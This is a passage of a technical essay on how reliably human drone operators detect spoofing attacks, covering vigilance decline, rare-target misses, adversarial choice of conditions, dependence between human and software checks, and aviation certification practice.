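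These estimates are more trustworthy for comparing designs. If a new screen removes the distraction in the HEART example, the predicted error rate falls by a factor of 2.5 whichever base rate the analyst chose, as long as the probabilities stay well below 1. The multiplier could still be wrong, but the choice of base rate, which is the largest source of disagreement, no longer affects the comparison.

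## Whether a measured error rate holds in a real mission

The Duke participants caught 78 percent of the real attacks in 18-minute sessions in which about half the alerts were real. A program launched the attacks on a schedule, with no adversary trying to make them succeed. A real mission can differ in all of these respects, and a modeller who enters 0.78 as the operator's hit rate assumes that none of the differences matters.

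The experiment also did not test whether people notice an attack unprompted, because an alert came before every decision. Without an alert, the hit rate is the probability that the operator looks at the right drone in time, multiplied by the probability that they then judge it correctly. The experiment measured only the second of these probabilities. An operator who looks at half of the attacked drones in time, and judges them as well as the Duke participants did, would catch 39 percent of the attacks.

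### A long watch

People get worse at watching for something as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. In laboratory tasks, most of the decline appears within the first half hour. *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wohleber, Matthews and colleagues, 2019) tested for it in 131 students who each supervised four simulated drones for two hours. In the harder of the two main tasks, software marked the tanks it classified as hostile, and the participant had 20 seconds to accept or reject its advice on whether to strike. The advice was right 60 percent of the time for one group and 86.7 percent for the other.

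In the group with poor advice, accuracy on this task held up for 45 minutes, fell for the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. Participants could see on the map that the drones were nearly home, which may have encouraged a final effort. At its lowest, accuracy was about two standard deviations below its starting level. In the group with better advice, accuracy dipped less, after the first hour. A test as short as a Duke session would have ended before either decline began.

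Some of the changes in accuracy may come from the pictures rather than the people. On the easier task, counting symbols on a map, accuracy dropped in both groups in the second and fourth quarter-hours, possibly because those periods had harder pictures. Harder pictures can't easily explain the worst quarter-hour on the harder task, because the group with better advice had no significant drop then.

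In *Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations*, Kelley, Hayes and colleagues (2020) tested 22 US soldiers in an army drone simulator. The soldiers, who were not specifically drone operators, watched a map for changed symbols and threats. When four events occurred per minute, accuracy fell from about 92 percent in the first 15 minutes to 88 percent in the next 15, then to roughly 80 percent for the rest of the two hours. When 19 events occurred per minute, accuracy averaged about 91 percent.

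The statistical evidence for this decline is weak. An analysis of both conditions together found no significant effect, and the effect of time in the quiet condition barely reached significance. The printed response times also contradict the text about which condition was slower. But if the figures are roughly right, the error rate more than doubled within 45 minutes.

The soldiers' results also fit the road-surveillance model badly. That model gives a rested operator an accuracy of 0.9 under low workload and 0.8 under high workload, nearly the reverse of what the soldiers achieved after half an hour. Its fatigue counter rises with each picture attempted, yet the soldiers in the busy condition handled almost five times as many events without a reliable decline in the first session. The model would represent this kind of boredom better if it tracked elapsed time instead of the number of pictures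 attempted.

Quick responses to alerts can hide an operator's inattention, so they are poor evidence that the operator would notice events without alerts. Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and distraction in multiple unmanned vehicle supervisory control*, ran a four-hour simulation that needed the operator's input only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants became less able to keep their attention on the task, but they generally reacted faster to events that the system announced.

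The people who do best in a short test may not do best on a long watch. Participants with more video-game experience did better in the Duke experiment. In the long, quiet mission used in *Assessing the impact of low workload in supervisory control of networked unmanned vehicles*, participants with more gaming experience were worse at destroying hostile targets.

Kelley and colleagues note that drone operators often work eight-hour shifts. Their simulated mission lasted four hours with a break in the middle, and participants had to have slept for at least six hours the night before. The results therefore don't cover the end of a night shift. HEART's multiplier for the worst time of day would raise the Duke miss rate from 0.22 to 0.53, but that multiplier covers many kinds of work, so it is only a rough guide to this task.

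Training should lower the error rate. The students, soldiers and volunteers in these experiments had only minutes or hours of practice, and a specialist would probably do better. But skills also fade, as Bainbridge warned, and none of these experiments retested participants months later. The Duke hit rate could be too low for someone who has just taken a course on spoofing and too high for the same person after a year without an attack.

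### Attacks that hardly ever come

People miss targets more often when targets are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rare has raised miss rates in laboratory searches from 10 percent to between 30 and 40 percent. They combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition in which 40 to 60 percent of cases contained a target and one in which 1 to 30 percent did.

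In signal detection terms, people became much more reluctant to report a target but did not reliably get worse at telling targets from other things. The shift was no smaller for professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. The average shift is probably an overestimate, because the larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts. Fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data, and few covered targets rarer than 1 in 100. Mitroff and Biggs studied such targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using data from millions of trials, and found that searches for exceedingly rare items are highly prone to error.

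Suppose rare attacks shift a drone operator's threshold by the amount needed to raise a miss rate from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent. With the Duke participants' sensitivity, the hit rate would fall from 78 percent to between 40 and 51 percent, and the false-alarm rate from 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. In the small mission, the probability of entering the hazard zone would rise from 0.022 to between 0.049 and 0.060. A modeller who combined the real mission's attack frequency with the hit rate from a test in which half the trials were attacks would be using a hit rate that doesn't apply at that frequency.

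This calculation is probably too pessimistic for a geolocation task. The effect is larger when people learn after every case whether they were right, and Caruso and colleagues cite a face-matching experiment in which it appeared only with such feedback. Comparing a camera picture with a map is more like matching two faces than searching a suitcase for a knife. An operator who clears a drone usually gets no immediate confirmation, which should weaken the effect. In some classification tasks without feedback, people even start to see the rare category more readily.

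The cause of the misses also matters to a modeller. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people, comparing conditions where targets appeared in 10 percent and 50 percent of searches, and attributed the misses mainly to lapses of attention. An operator whose mind wanders might answer "match" without really looking. The table compares such an operator with one who looks every time but has a higher threshold.

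| Operator | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| as measured at Duke | 78% | 16% |
| higher threshold | 47% | 3% |
| answers "match" without looking on 40% of checks | 47% | 10% |

Both changes are equally dangerous, but the operator who doesn't look causes more wasted flights. An instruction to report any doubt would help the operator with the higher threshold, but it wouldn't help with checks the operator never looked at. A modeller who knows only the hit rate therefore can't predict which remedy will work.

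### How many drones one person can check

The Duke participants detected attacks about as well with six drones as with three, but this is weak evidence about much larger fleets, because each additional drone needs some of the operator's time.

Suppose each drone needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention every 10 minutes on average, at random moments. The chance that a new alert has to wait is then roughly the share of time the operator is busy.

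| Drones | Share of the operator's time in use |
|---|---|
| 3 | 15% |
| 6 | 30% |
| 15 | 75% |
| 20 | 100% |

With twenty drones, the queue keeps growing. Butler and colleagues imagine one supervisor for fifty delivery drones, who could keep up only if each drone needed help less than once every 25 minutes.

An operator with a zero error rate per check can still lose a drone if its alert has to wait. If a check takes 20 seconds and a drone reaches the hazard 30 seconds after its alert, an operator who has just started another check will finish checking that drone's alert 10 seconds too late. In the study by Wohleber and colleagues, participants let more pictures expire unopened after the first 45 minutes, although the task was meant to be undemanding. A model must therefore include the probability that the operator gets to the check at all, which depends on the fleet and the time into the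 mission as well as the person.

The soldiers' results at four events per minute suggest that fewer drones are not always safer, so a model that penalises only heavy workloads could give the wrong fleet size.

### An attacker who chooses the place and the time

Engineers can measure how often motor bearings fail, average over many flights and use the result for the next flight, because bearing wear doesn't depend on what an enemy wants. But an attacker who knows when operators make mistakes can make those situations more common in a mission than they were in the test.

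Places that look alike are the simplest case. Suppose an attacker can divert a drone at any of six places. At five of them the operator would notice the false position with probability 0.90. The sixth is a housing estate much like the one on the planned route, and there the probability is 0.60. The average is

$$\frac{5\times0.90+0.60}{6}=0.85.$$

If attacks were spread evenly over the six places, the operator would miss 15 percent of them. An attacker with a map can choose the housing estate every time, and the same operator then misses 40 percent. The average hit rate of 0.85 is accurate for random attacks, but a guarantee against an attacker who can choose the place needs the lowest hit rate, $\min_x h(x)$ over all places $x$ within reach.

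Pooling test results hides the low hit rate at the housing estate. If an experimenter stages 40 test attacks at each place and combines all 240, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.89, which is narrow but excludes the estate's true rate of 0.60. The 40 attacks there would give an interval of about 0.43 to 0.75, so a guarantee might have to assume a hit rate as low as 0.43. The planner can respond by choosing a route on which the attacker can't reach the housing estate. That raises the average hit rate only from 0.85 to 0.90, but it raises the guaranteed rate from 0.60 to 0.90.

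The same reasoning applies to time. An operator with six drones may be busy for only 30 percent of a shift, but an attacker who can tell when a delivery rush starts can strike then, so the relevant figure is the operator's hit rate during busy periods. An attacker who can't observe the operator's workload is less able to pick a busy period. A model can reflect that, provided the guarantee includes an explicit assumption about what the attacker doesn't know.

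An attacker can make the operator's task harder by triggering false alerts. Each one takes time to check, so an alert on one drone can delay the check on another. Many false alerts also make real attacks a smaller share of the total. If nine alerts in ten are false, the operator is in the rare-target conditions described above and may learn after each flight that the drone was fine. Such feedback strengthens the reluctance to report an attack.

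Wohleber and colleagues' results partly support the idea that bad advice wears down trust. On the harder task, participants followed the software's recommendations less and less over the two hours, and the decline was steeper in the group whose advice was right only 60 percent of the time. By the end, participants relied on the software less than its accuracy justified. Reliance also declined somewhat in the other group, so false advice is only part of the explanation. Nobody in the experiment was trying to mislead the participants.

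### Misjudging risk in a predictable direction

An operator's decisions can also be wrong in the same way every time. *A Game of Drones* (Sanjab, Saad and Başar, 2019) studies this in a contest between a drone operator, who wants a delivery to arrive quickly, and an interdictor, who wants to stop or delay it. The map consists of danger points joined by flight paths. The interdictor first chooses the probability of attacking from each point, and the operator then chooses a route. If an attack succeeds, the operator must send a new drone from the start.

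If the interdictor always waits at point $n$, where an attack succeeds with probability $p_n$, a route through that point takes on average

$$T+\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}\,(t_n+t_a).$$

Here $T$ is the flying time for the whole route, $t_n$ is the flying time to point $n$, and $t_a$ is the time needed to notice the loss and prepare a replacement. The fraction is the expected number of drones lost before one gets through.

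The example has ten points and 18 routes. When both sides calculate correctly, the interdictor attacks one of three points on the shortest routes, with probabilities of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. The shortest route takes 16.8 time units without an attack. The operator picks a route that takes 21.1 units but passes only the point least likely to be attacked. A hand calculation from the published numbers gives an expected delivery time of about 23 units for this longer route and 29 for the shortest.

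Sanjab and colleagues then replaced the correct calculation with prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risky choices. People in this theory compare each outcome with a reference point, here a target delivery time, and losses weigh more heavily than gains. They also distort probabilities. The formula turns a true probability $\eta$ into the weight

$$w(\eta)=\frac{\eta^\gamma}{\big(\eta^\gamma+(1-\eta)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}},$$

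where $\gamma=1$ means no distortion and smaller values mean more. These weights follow from the formula at two of the settings in the paper:

| True probability | Weight with $\gamma=0.5$ | Weight with $\gamma=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 10.6% |
| 20% | 24.8% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 35.4% | 10.5% |
| 90% | 59.3% | 17.5% |

When both sides were biased, the expected delivery time ranged from 7.5 percent shorter to 14.4 percent longer than in the unbiased game, depending on the target time. When the target was so early that every delivery would be late, the operator gambled on the shortest route. This worked fairly well because the interdictor, who was also biased, had not concentrated on that route.

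Against an unbiased interdictor, the operator's bias always made the mission take longer, by up to 21.5 percent. That largest figure comes from $\gamma=0.25$, where the table shows a 20 percent risk getting less weight than a 1 percent risk, which is implausible for anyone. At the paper's usual setting of 0.5, the increase was only between 1 and 4 percent as the weight given to losses varied. All of these figures come from simulations with assumed settings, and Sanjab and colleagues did not test any operators.

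They also say in a footnote that the human designs the routing policy and the drone carries it out by itself. Their results therefore concern a planner's judgement before the flight more than an operator's answer during it. Software that calculates the risks correctly would avoid the bias in route planning. But an operator who must decide quickly whether to bring a drone home after an uncertain check could still misjudge the odds as the theory describes.

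A single error rate can't distinguish bias from random error, whatever the size of the bias in practice. Suppose two operators each choose the northern of two routes on half of their flights. One chooses at random, while the other goes north whenever a delivery is running late, which happens on half the days. An attacker who has to pick a route in advance meets the first operator's drone half the time, but can meet the second's every time by checking whether the delivery is late. A Markov chain with a fixed probability of 0.5 describes both operators identically.

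Asking the operator again doesn't help much against a bias, but the modeller can anticipate a bias more easily than a random slip. In the game with $\gamma=0.25$, the interdictor concentrated on the points that the biased operator would pass. An operator who knew this and calculated correctly would have cut the expected delivery time by 30 percent, to below its level in the unbiased game. Relying on a bias is therefore risky for an attacker, because the operator may have corrected it.

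### What the modeller can do about it

One reply from supporters of error rates is to use separate hit rates for each place, for quiet and busy periods, and for the first and second half hour of a watch. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme (2009) built models of a single operator with several unmanned vehicles and found that the models accurately described the observed performance of such teams.

If the model includes an attacker, the algorithm should let the attacker choose among those situations, so that the guarantee uses the worst one the attacker can bring about. This often suggests a practical remedy, such as shortening the watch. If accuracy fell in service as it did for the soldiers in the quiet condition, a two-hour watch would support a rate of 0.80 and a half-hour watch 0.88. Separate rates still don't protect against an attacker who finds a seventh place.

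New tests can reveal weaknesses that the designers missed. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) describe one of their own test flights, in which a drone crossed its geofence and climbed to 734 feet, above the legal limit of 400. The pilot had not set what the drone should do at the fence and had left the throttle in the wrong position, then lost track of where the drone was heading and reacted too late.

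Chambers and colleagues' method searches for such combinations by automatically varying human inputs. The first stage runs many tests with simulated people and simulated drones. Selected tests then go to real people with simulated drones, and those that pass a safety review go to real flights, with distractions such as sun glare. They argue that such testing is needed because formal models of how people might misuse a drone are unlikely to be complete.

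This shows which mistakes would be dangerous, but not how often people make them, because an app tells the participants what to do. Measuring a rate under realistic conditions takes much longer. If one alert in a hundred is real, an experimenter needs about 4,000 alerts to observe 40 real attacks. At 30 seconds each, that is 33 hours of checks. The experimenter can save time by making attacks more common, but operators may behave differently when attacks are rare.

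Planted test cases avoid some of this difficulty. Airport screening systems already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real luggage and tell the screener straight afterwards that the weapon was a test. A drone control system could occasionally show the operator a false position on the map while using the true one itself, and intercept the operator's answer before it affected the flight. Because the software has the true position, it can score the operator's answers during real work, including at the end of a shift.

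Planted cases may also improve detection, since they make targets more common. If 1 percent of alerts are real attacks and the system adds one planted attack for every nine alerts, about 11 percent of what the operator checks will look like an attack. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with people who searched for rare letters on a screen. In one experiment, 32 participants found 75.6 percent of the real targets when the session included planted ones and 68.0 percent when it did not. False alarms did not increase significantly.

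The benefit depended on what the planted cases looked like. In another experiment, participants looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding real Ts but no better at finding Os. Eye tracking showed that participants looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain the difference. An operator who practises on drones that suddenly turn 45 degrees may get no better at noticing one that drifts slowly sideways, which would give an attacker a reason to choose the slow drift.

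Earlier attempts also had mixed results. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection but increased false alarms. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each image.

A modeller could also estimate the operator's current error rate during the mission and change the plan when it rises, but indirect signs such as brain activity or stress are not yet good enough for a guarantee. Kelley and colleagues recorded the soldiers' brain activity and found that one measure was less than 1 percent higher in the busy condition, while two others did not differ. In the study by Wohleber and colleagues, people who reported more distress tended to be more accurate on the harder task if the software's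 advice was good and less accurate if it was poor. A high stress reading could therefore predict either higher or lower accuracy, depending on the mission.

Planted attacks give more direct evidence, but slowly. Suppose an operator's hit rate may have dropped from 0.85 to 0.60, and the software raises a warning if the operator misses at least four of the last ten planted attacks. The warning would be raised about 5 percent of the time if the hit rate were still 0.85, and only 62 percent of the time if it had dropped to 0.60. With one planted attack every ten minutes, collecting ten answers takes 100 minutes. Until then, and often afterwards, the guarantee has to allow for a hit rate of 0.60.

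## Whether errors are independent of each other and of the machine's

If an operator misses one attack in five on each check and the misses are independent, the chance that an attack gets past three checks is $0.2^3=0.008$. Multiplying error rates this way can produce a strong guarantee from weak checks, but it is valid only if a miss on one check doesn't make a miss on the next more likely.

### The same operator looks again

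Suppose half of all operators miss 40 percent of attacks and the other half miss none. The average miss rate is still 20 percent, but the chance of three misses in a row is

$$\tfrac12\times0.4^3+\tfrac12\times0^3=0.032,$$

four times the independent figure. Only the weaker operators ever miss, so after one miss the chance of another is 0.4. Any variation between operators has a similar effect, because the average of the cubes is never smaller than the cube of the average.

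The same variation makes a run of successes more likely. If an operator has to catch three separate attacks, the probability of catching all three is $0.8^3=0.51$ under independence and $\tfrac12\times1+\tfrac12\times0.6^3=0.61$ for the mixed group. Assuming independence therefore underestimates the chance of mission success when every check has to succeed, and overestimates it when one success out of several is enough.

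In the spoofing game, the drone needs several successful checks but can ask again after a failed one. Elfar and colleagues assume that earlier attempts don't affect the chance of success, so three attempts at the same place, each with a 0.8 chance of success, succeed at least once with probability 0.992. But an operator looking at two nearly identical places may well give the same wrong answer all three times.

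Experimenters can measure how often people repeat a mistake. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, showed 20 students 300 pictures of scattered letters, each picture twice, and asked whether there was a T among the Ls. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be a student's miss rates on the two showings, and $P_{12}$ the share of Ts missed both times. If the misses are random lapses, $P_{12}=P_1P_2$. If the student misses the same Ts every time, $P_{12}$ equals the smaller of $P_1$ and $P_2$. Between these extremes, the share of targets that the person can't find however often they look is

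$$d=\frac{P_{12}-P_1P_2}{1-P_1-P_2+P_{12}}.$$

For the students, $d$ was not significantly different from zero, so a second look would have helped about as much as multiplying the error rates predicts. But the letters were white on plain grey, and Li and colleagues point out that targets in mammograms and luggage X-rays are harder to see. Geolocation tasks also differ from the experiment, because an operator who mistakes one housing estate for a similar one will probably do so again on a second look.

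Suppose an operator misses 20 percent of attacks on any single look and 10 percent on both of two looks. Then $d$ is 8.6 percent, and on each look the operator misses 12.5 percent of the remaining attacks through random lapses. A third look cuts the share of missed attacks only from 10 to 8.8 percent, and more looks cannot bring it below 8.6 percent. To do better, the operator needs a different picture, perhaps one taken after the drone has reached more distinctive ground.

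### A second operator looks

A second person may be more alert than the first, but they may have had the same training and be using the same outdated map. THERP has formulas for dependence between successive actions, which an analyst can also apply to two people. If the second action fails with probability $k$ on its own, its failure probability after a first failure is

$$a+(1-a)k,$$

where $a$ is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. THERP gives five levels. The last two columns show the chance that both people fail if each fails with probability $k$.

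| Dependence | $a$ | THERP formula | Second miss after a first, $k=0.2$ | Both miss, $k=0.2$ | Both fail, $k=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | $k$ | 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.000001 |
| low | 1/20 | $(1+19k)/20$ | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0.00005 |
| moderate | 1/7 | $(1+6k)/7$ | 0.31 | 0.063 | 0.00014 |
| high | 1/2 | $(1+k)/2$ | 0.60 | 0.120 | 0.0005 |
| complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 0.001 |

Dependence matters most when errors are rare. If two people each have an error rate of 0.2, low dependence between their errors makes it only a fifth more likely that both fail, compared with about fifty times more likely at a rate of 0.001. A claim that two careful people will both fail only once in a million times therefore depends almost entirely on their errors being independent.

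The formula also works for one person who makes several checks, with the correlation between that person's answers in place of $a$. In the Duke experiment, this correlation was about 0.1, so after one miss, the chance that the same person misses the next attack rises from 22 to about 30 percent. These figures are for two different attacks, and the chance of a second miss could be higher if the person looks at the same picture again.

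THERP's values for $a$ have little behind them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, report that the values had no documented technical basis, that the handbook itself recommended revising them, and that analysts have used them unchanged for more than forty years. They propose estimating $a$ from data. If the first action failed $w$ times, and both actions failed in $m$ of those cases, then

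$$a=\frac{m/w-k}{1-k}.$$

They applied this to students who started up a simulated nuclear reactor. In eight example pairs of actions, $a$ ranged from 20 to 100 percent, always above THERP's moderate level. But each example comes from 12 to 16 trials with only one or two double failures, and one of the 100 percent estimates comes from a single trial.

Yang and Park's choice of $k$ also raises their estimates of $a$. They used SPAR-H's rate for simple actions, 0.001, because the failure rates in their data might already include the effects of earlier mistakes. But the students failed at one of the actions in a third of the trials. Using that observed rate for $k$ lowers one estimate of $a$ from 53 to 30 percent, and the true value could be anywhere between the two.

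Dependence can also be negative. Herberger and Boring (2016), in *Human Failure Event Dependence*, describe cases in which an error makes a later success more likely. For example, a second operator might look more carefully after noticing that the first was tired. THERP's failure formulas don't allow for this, because $a$ is never below zero.

Experiments on double checking have had mixed results. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, reviews two aviation studies in which pairs of people monitoring an autopilot detected no more failures than one person. In a simulated chemical plant, people in pairs each checked so much less that together they did not check significantly more than one person alone. Psychologists call this drop in effort social loafing. Some mammography studies found that a second reader helped a little, while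 others found no benefit or too many extra false alarms.

Cymek's own experiments were more encouraging. Participants searched images resembling mammograms for rare targets, either alone or as one of two inspectors working in turn. The pairs found more targets than people working alone, whether or not the second inspector could see the first one's marks. When the marks were hidden, there was no sign of social loafing, though the pairs raised more false alarms than people working alone. When the marks were visible, the second inspector searched for less time and raised fewer false alarms than the first.

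On a drone mission, it therefore makes sense for the second operator to answer before seeing the first one's answer. This prevents one operator from influencing the other, but both can still mistake the same housing estate for the one on the map.

### When the operator backs up the software

Software that looks for spoofing can share an operator's difficulties too. Let $p_M(x)$ be the probability that the machine misses attack $x$, and $p_H(x)$ the probability that the human does. Even if neither influences the other, the chance that both miss a randomly chosen attack is

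$$P(\text{both miss})=P_M\,P_H+\operatorname{cov}\big(p_M(x),p_H(x)\big),$$

where $P_M$ and $P_H$ are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the attacks that are hard for the machine also tend to be hard for the human.

Suppose the machine misses exactly the hardest 10 percent of attacks. The operator misses 65 percent of those and 15 percent of the rest, for an overall miss rate of 20 percent. If their errors were independent, both would miss $0.1\times0.2=2$ percent of attacks, but in this case both miss $0.1\times0.65=6.5$ percent. The 4.5-point difference is the covariance of their errors.

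A less accurate machine might therefore work better with the operator. If another machine missed 20 percent of attacks but the operator caught 90 percent of those, the two together would miss only 2 percent. An engineer who compared only the machines' own miss rates would choose the wrong machine.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, developed this analysis for breast cancer screening. A computer marks suspicious areas on an X-ray, and a specialist, called a reader, decides whether to recall the patient for tests. The intended procedure is for the reader to examine the X-ray before looking at the marks. Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers always do this, so they wrote a second model in which the marks can influence the reader. For each class of cases $x$, the probability that the reader misses a cancer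 is

$$P(\text{reader misses}\mid\text{computer marks it})+p_M(x)\,t(x),$$

where $t(x)$ is how much the reader's miss rate rises when the computer fails to mark the cancer. If $t(x)$ is 1, the reader is right exactly when the computer is. If it is 0, the reader does equally well whether or not the computer marks the cancer.

In their example, which uses invented but realistic numbers, 90 percent of cancers are easy and 10 percent are difficult. The computer misses 7 percent of the easy ones and 41 percent of the difficult ones. When the computer misses a cancer, the reader's miss rate rises from 14 to 18 percent for easy cancers and from 40 to 90 percent for difficult ones. The table shows the effect of improving the computer while the readers stay the same. The last row follows from the same formula.

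| Change to the computer | Cancers that readers miss |
|---|---|
| none | 18.9% |
| a tenth as many misses on easy cancers | 18.7% |
| a tenth as many misses on difficult cancers | 17.1% |
| no misses at all | 16.6% |

Most of the benefit comes from the difficult cancers, although they are rare, because readers depend on the computer for these. Even a perfect computer would not prevent most of the misses, because readers also miss cancers that it has marked.

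The method transfers well to drones. A modeller can divide attacks by terrain and size of deviation, then measure the operator's miss rate separately for attacks the software caught and attacks it missed. The average rate at which the software and the operator both miss an attack transfers less well, because an attacker could choose only the hardest attacks. In the earlier example, the hardest 10 percent would get past both checks 65 percent of the time.

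The total miss rate also depends on how the mission combines the two checks. If the operator checks a drone only after a software alert, the operator can filter out false alerts but can't catch attacks the software missed. If the software misses 10 percent of attacks and the operator misses 22 percent of the flagged ones, as in the Duke experiment, the total missed is $0.1+0.9\times0.22$, or about 30 percent.

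### When the machine's mistake becomes the operator's

The covariance identity assumes that the machine's output doesn't change the operator's judgement, but experiments with mammograms suggest that it can. *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) compared 20 readers who had the computer's marks for a set of 60 cases with 19 others who saw the same cases without them. The computer had correctly marked only ten of the 30 cancers in the set.

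Readers recalled 52 percent of the cancers with the computer's help and 68 percent without it. In cases where the computer had made no marks, they recalled 21 percent with its help and 46 percent without it. Some of those cancers were probably invisible on the X-ray. After the researchers removed them, the figures were 33 and 54 percent, so the lack of marks was associated with a rise in the miss rate from 46 to 67 percent. Readers may have taken the lack of marks as a sign that the patient was healthy.

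The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, and only a handful of unmarked cancers remained after they excluded the invisible ones. The readers with the computer's help also knew from an earlier trial that the computer usually caught cancers, and nobody told them it would do much worse this time. But drone operators could be in the same position when an attacker finds a way past software that has always worked.

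An average can hide such harm. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed that earlier trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without the computer. The trial had found no significant average effect. In the reanalysis, the computer raised the share of easier cancers recalled by 1.6 percentage points for the 44 less discerning readers, and lowered the share of difficult ones recalled by 14.5 points for the six best. Six is a small group, and the researchers drew the groups after seeing the data, so the exact figures may not hold up. Still, a machine's mistakes could harm the decisions of a drone operator picked for exceptional skill more than those of a less skilled one.

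People also give up correct answers when a machine disagrees. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested 135 people in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw a quick series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall how one had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer 58.3 percent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 percent after the robot disagreed.

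By these figures, participants abandoned about 53 percent of their correct answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones, so they weren't following the robot blindly. People who changed their answers had also been less sure of them. But consider an operator who would catch 80 percent of attacks alone. If they abandoned 53 percent of their correct answers when the software wrongly reported no attack, they would catch less than 40 percent of the attacks it missed. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to resemble real military target identification. Participants also never learned whether the robot had been right, so they could not discover that its advice was worthless.

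People with military training may be less likely to follow an AI system into error. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shapes of their wings and tails. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from an earlier survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023). On the easier aircraft, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on an AI system's advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 percent after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

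The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Five practice trials measure skill only roughly, so the adjustment may not have removed the effect of skill. The cadets may have resisted bad advice simply because they could see that it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, though, this figure seems to include cases where a person's first answer already matched the advice and there was nothing to change.

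The kind of mistake a machine tends to make also affects how people use it. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, tested 68 people with an aid that warned of drone collisions. Participants acted on warnings more often when the aid tended to miss collisions than when it tended to give false alarms, but in the latter case they were more willing to rely on its silence. An engineer who changes the software's alarm threshold therefore can't assume the operator's error rates will stay the same.

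Better software can also make the operator less useful as a backup. Kahn and colleagues cite a review in which people made more over-reliance errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. If software upgrades cut the machine's miss rate from 10 to 5 percent, but the operator's miss rate on the attacks the machine missed rose from 40 to 80 percent, the share of attacks missed by both would stay at 4 percent.

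### What a modeller can do

One option is to put the shared cause of the errors into the model. At the start of a mission, a random step can decide whether the terrain is easy or hard, or whether the operator is one of the weaker ones. All the later error rates then depend on that hidden variable. If type $i$ has probability $w_i$ and miss rate $m_i$, the chance of $n$ misses in a row is

$$\sum_i w_i\,m_i^{\,n},$$

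which gives the 0.032 for the two kinds of operator. A model checker handles this without new theory, although each two-valued variable can double the number of states. Wang and Pinto list workload, trust, complacency and vigilance among the hidden states in existing models of people.

The modeller must hide this variable from the software, as with the drone's true position in the spoofing game. Otherwise, the software will plan to consult only the good operators.

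If nobody knows how the errors depend on each other, the modeller can use a bound that holds for any dependence. Two checks can't both miss an attack more often than the better one misses it:

$$P(\text{both miss})\leq\min(P_M,P_H).$$

The table applies this to the small mission, with software that misses 10 percent of attacks and an operator who misses 20 percent. The drone goes home if either reports an attack.

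| Assumption | Both miss | Probability of entering the hazard zone |
|---|---|---|
| operator alone | – | 0.02 |
| independent misses | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| hardest attacks shared, as in the example | 0.065 | 0.0065 |
| any dependence | at most 0.10 | at most 0.01 |

The last row depends only on the software's miss rate, so it holds even if the operator copies the software's answers, but only if the operator can't cancel the software's alarms. If the operator makes the final decision, an attack gets through whenever the operator misses it, and the guarantee must use the operator's miss rate when the software's advice is on the screen.

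A tighter bound requires data on how often both fail together. If an experimenter stages 200 attacks and both miss 13 of them, the 95 percent confidence interval for the double miss rate is about 3.5 to 11 percent, assuming the attacks are independent trials. This interval excludes the 2 percent obtained by multiplying the separate miss rates, but its upper end is no lower than the bound that holds under any dependence.

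The experimenter can learn more by running the software alone on thousands of recorded attacks, which takes little effort, and then showing operators the attacks it misses. If operators miss 130 out of 200, their miss rate on those attacks is between about 58 and 72 percent. If the software misses 10 percent of all attacks, then the software and the operator both miss at most about 7.2 percent. The operators need to see the software's wrong answers during the test, as they would on a mission. The test also has to include many attacks that the software catches, because operators who notice that it keeps failing will stop trusting it and will probably do better than they would in service.

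## What aviation safety rules accept about pilots

Before an aircraft enters service, aviation regulators have to decide how far to rely on its pilot, much as a drone modeller has to decide how far to rely on an operator. Regulators decline to assign a probability to pilot error when they certify an airliner's systems, but they have used numerical models of pilots for decades to assess collision-avoidance equipment.

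### Airliners: full credit or none

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets stricter limits on the probability of failures with worse effects. A catastrophic failure condition must have a probability of about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less, and no single failure may cause it. A "major" failure condition, which might significantly increase the crew's workload, may have a probability of up to about $10^{-5}$ per flight hour.

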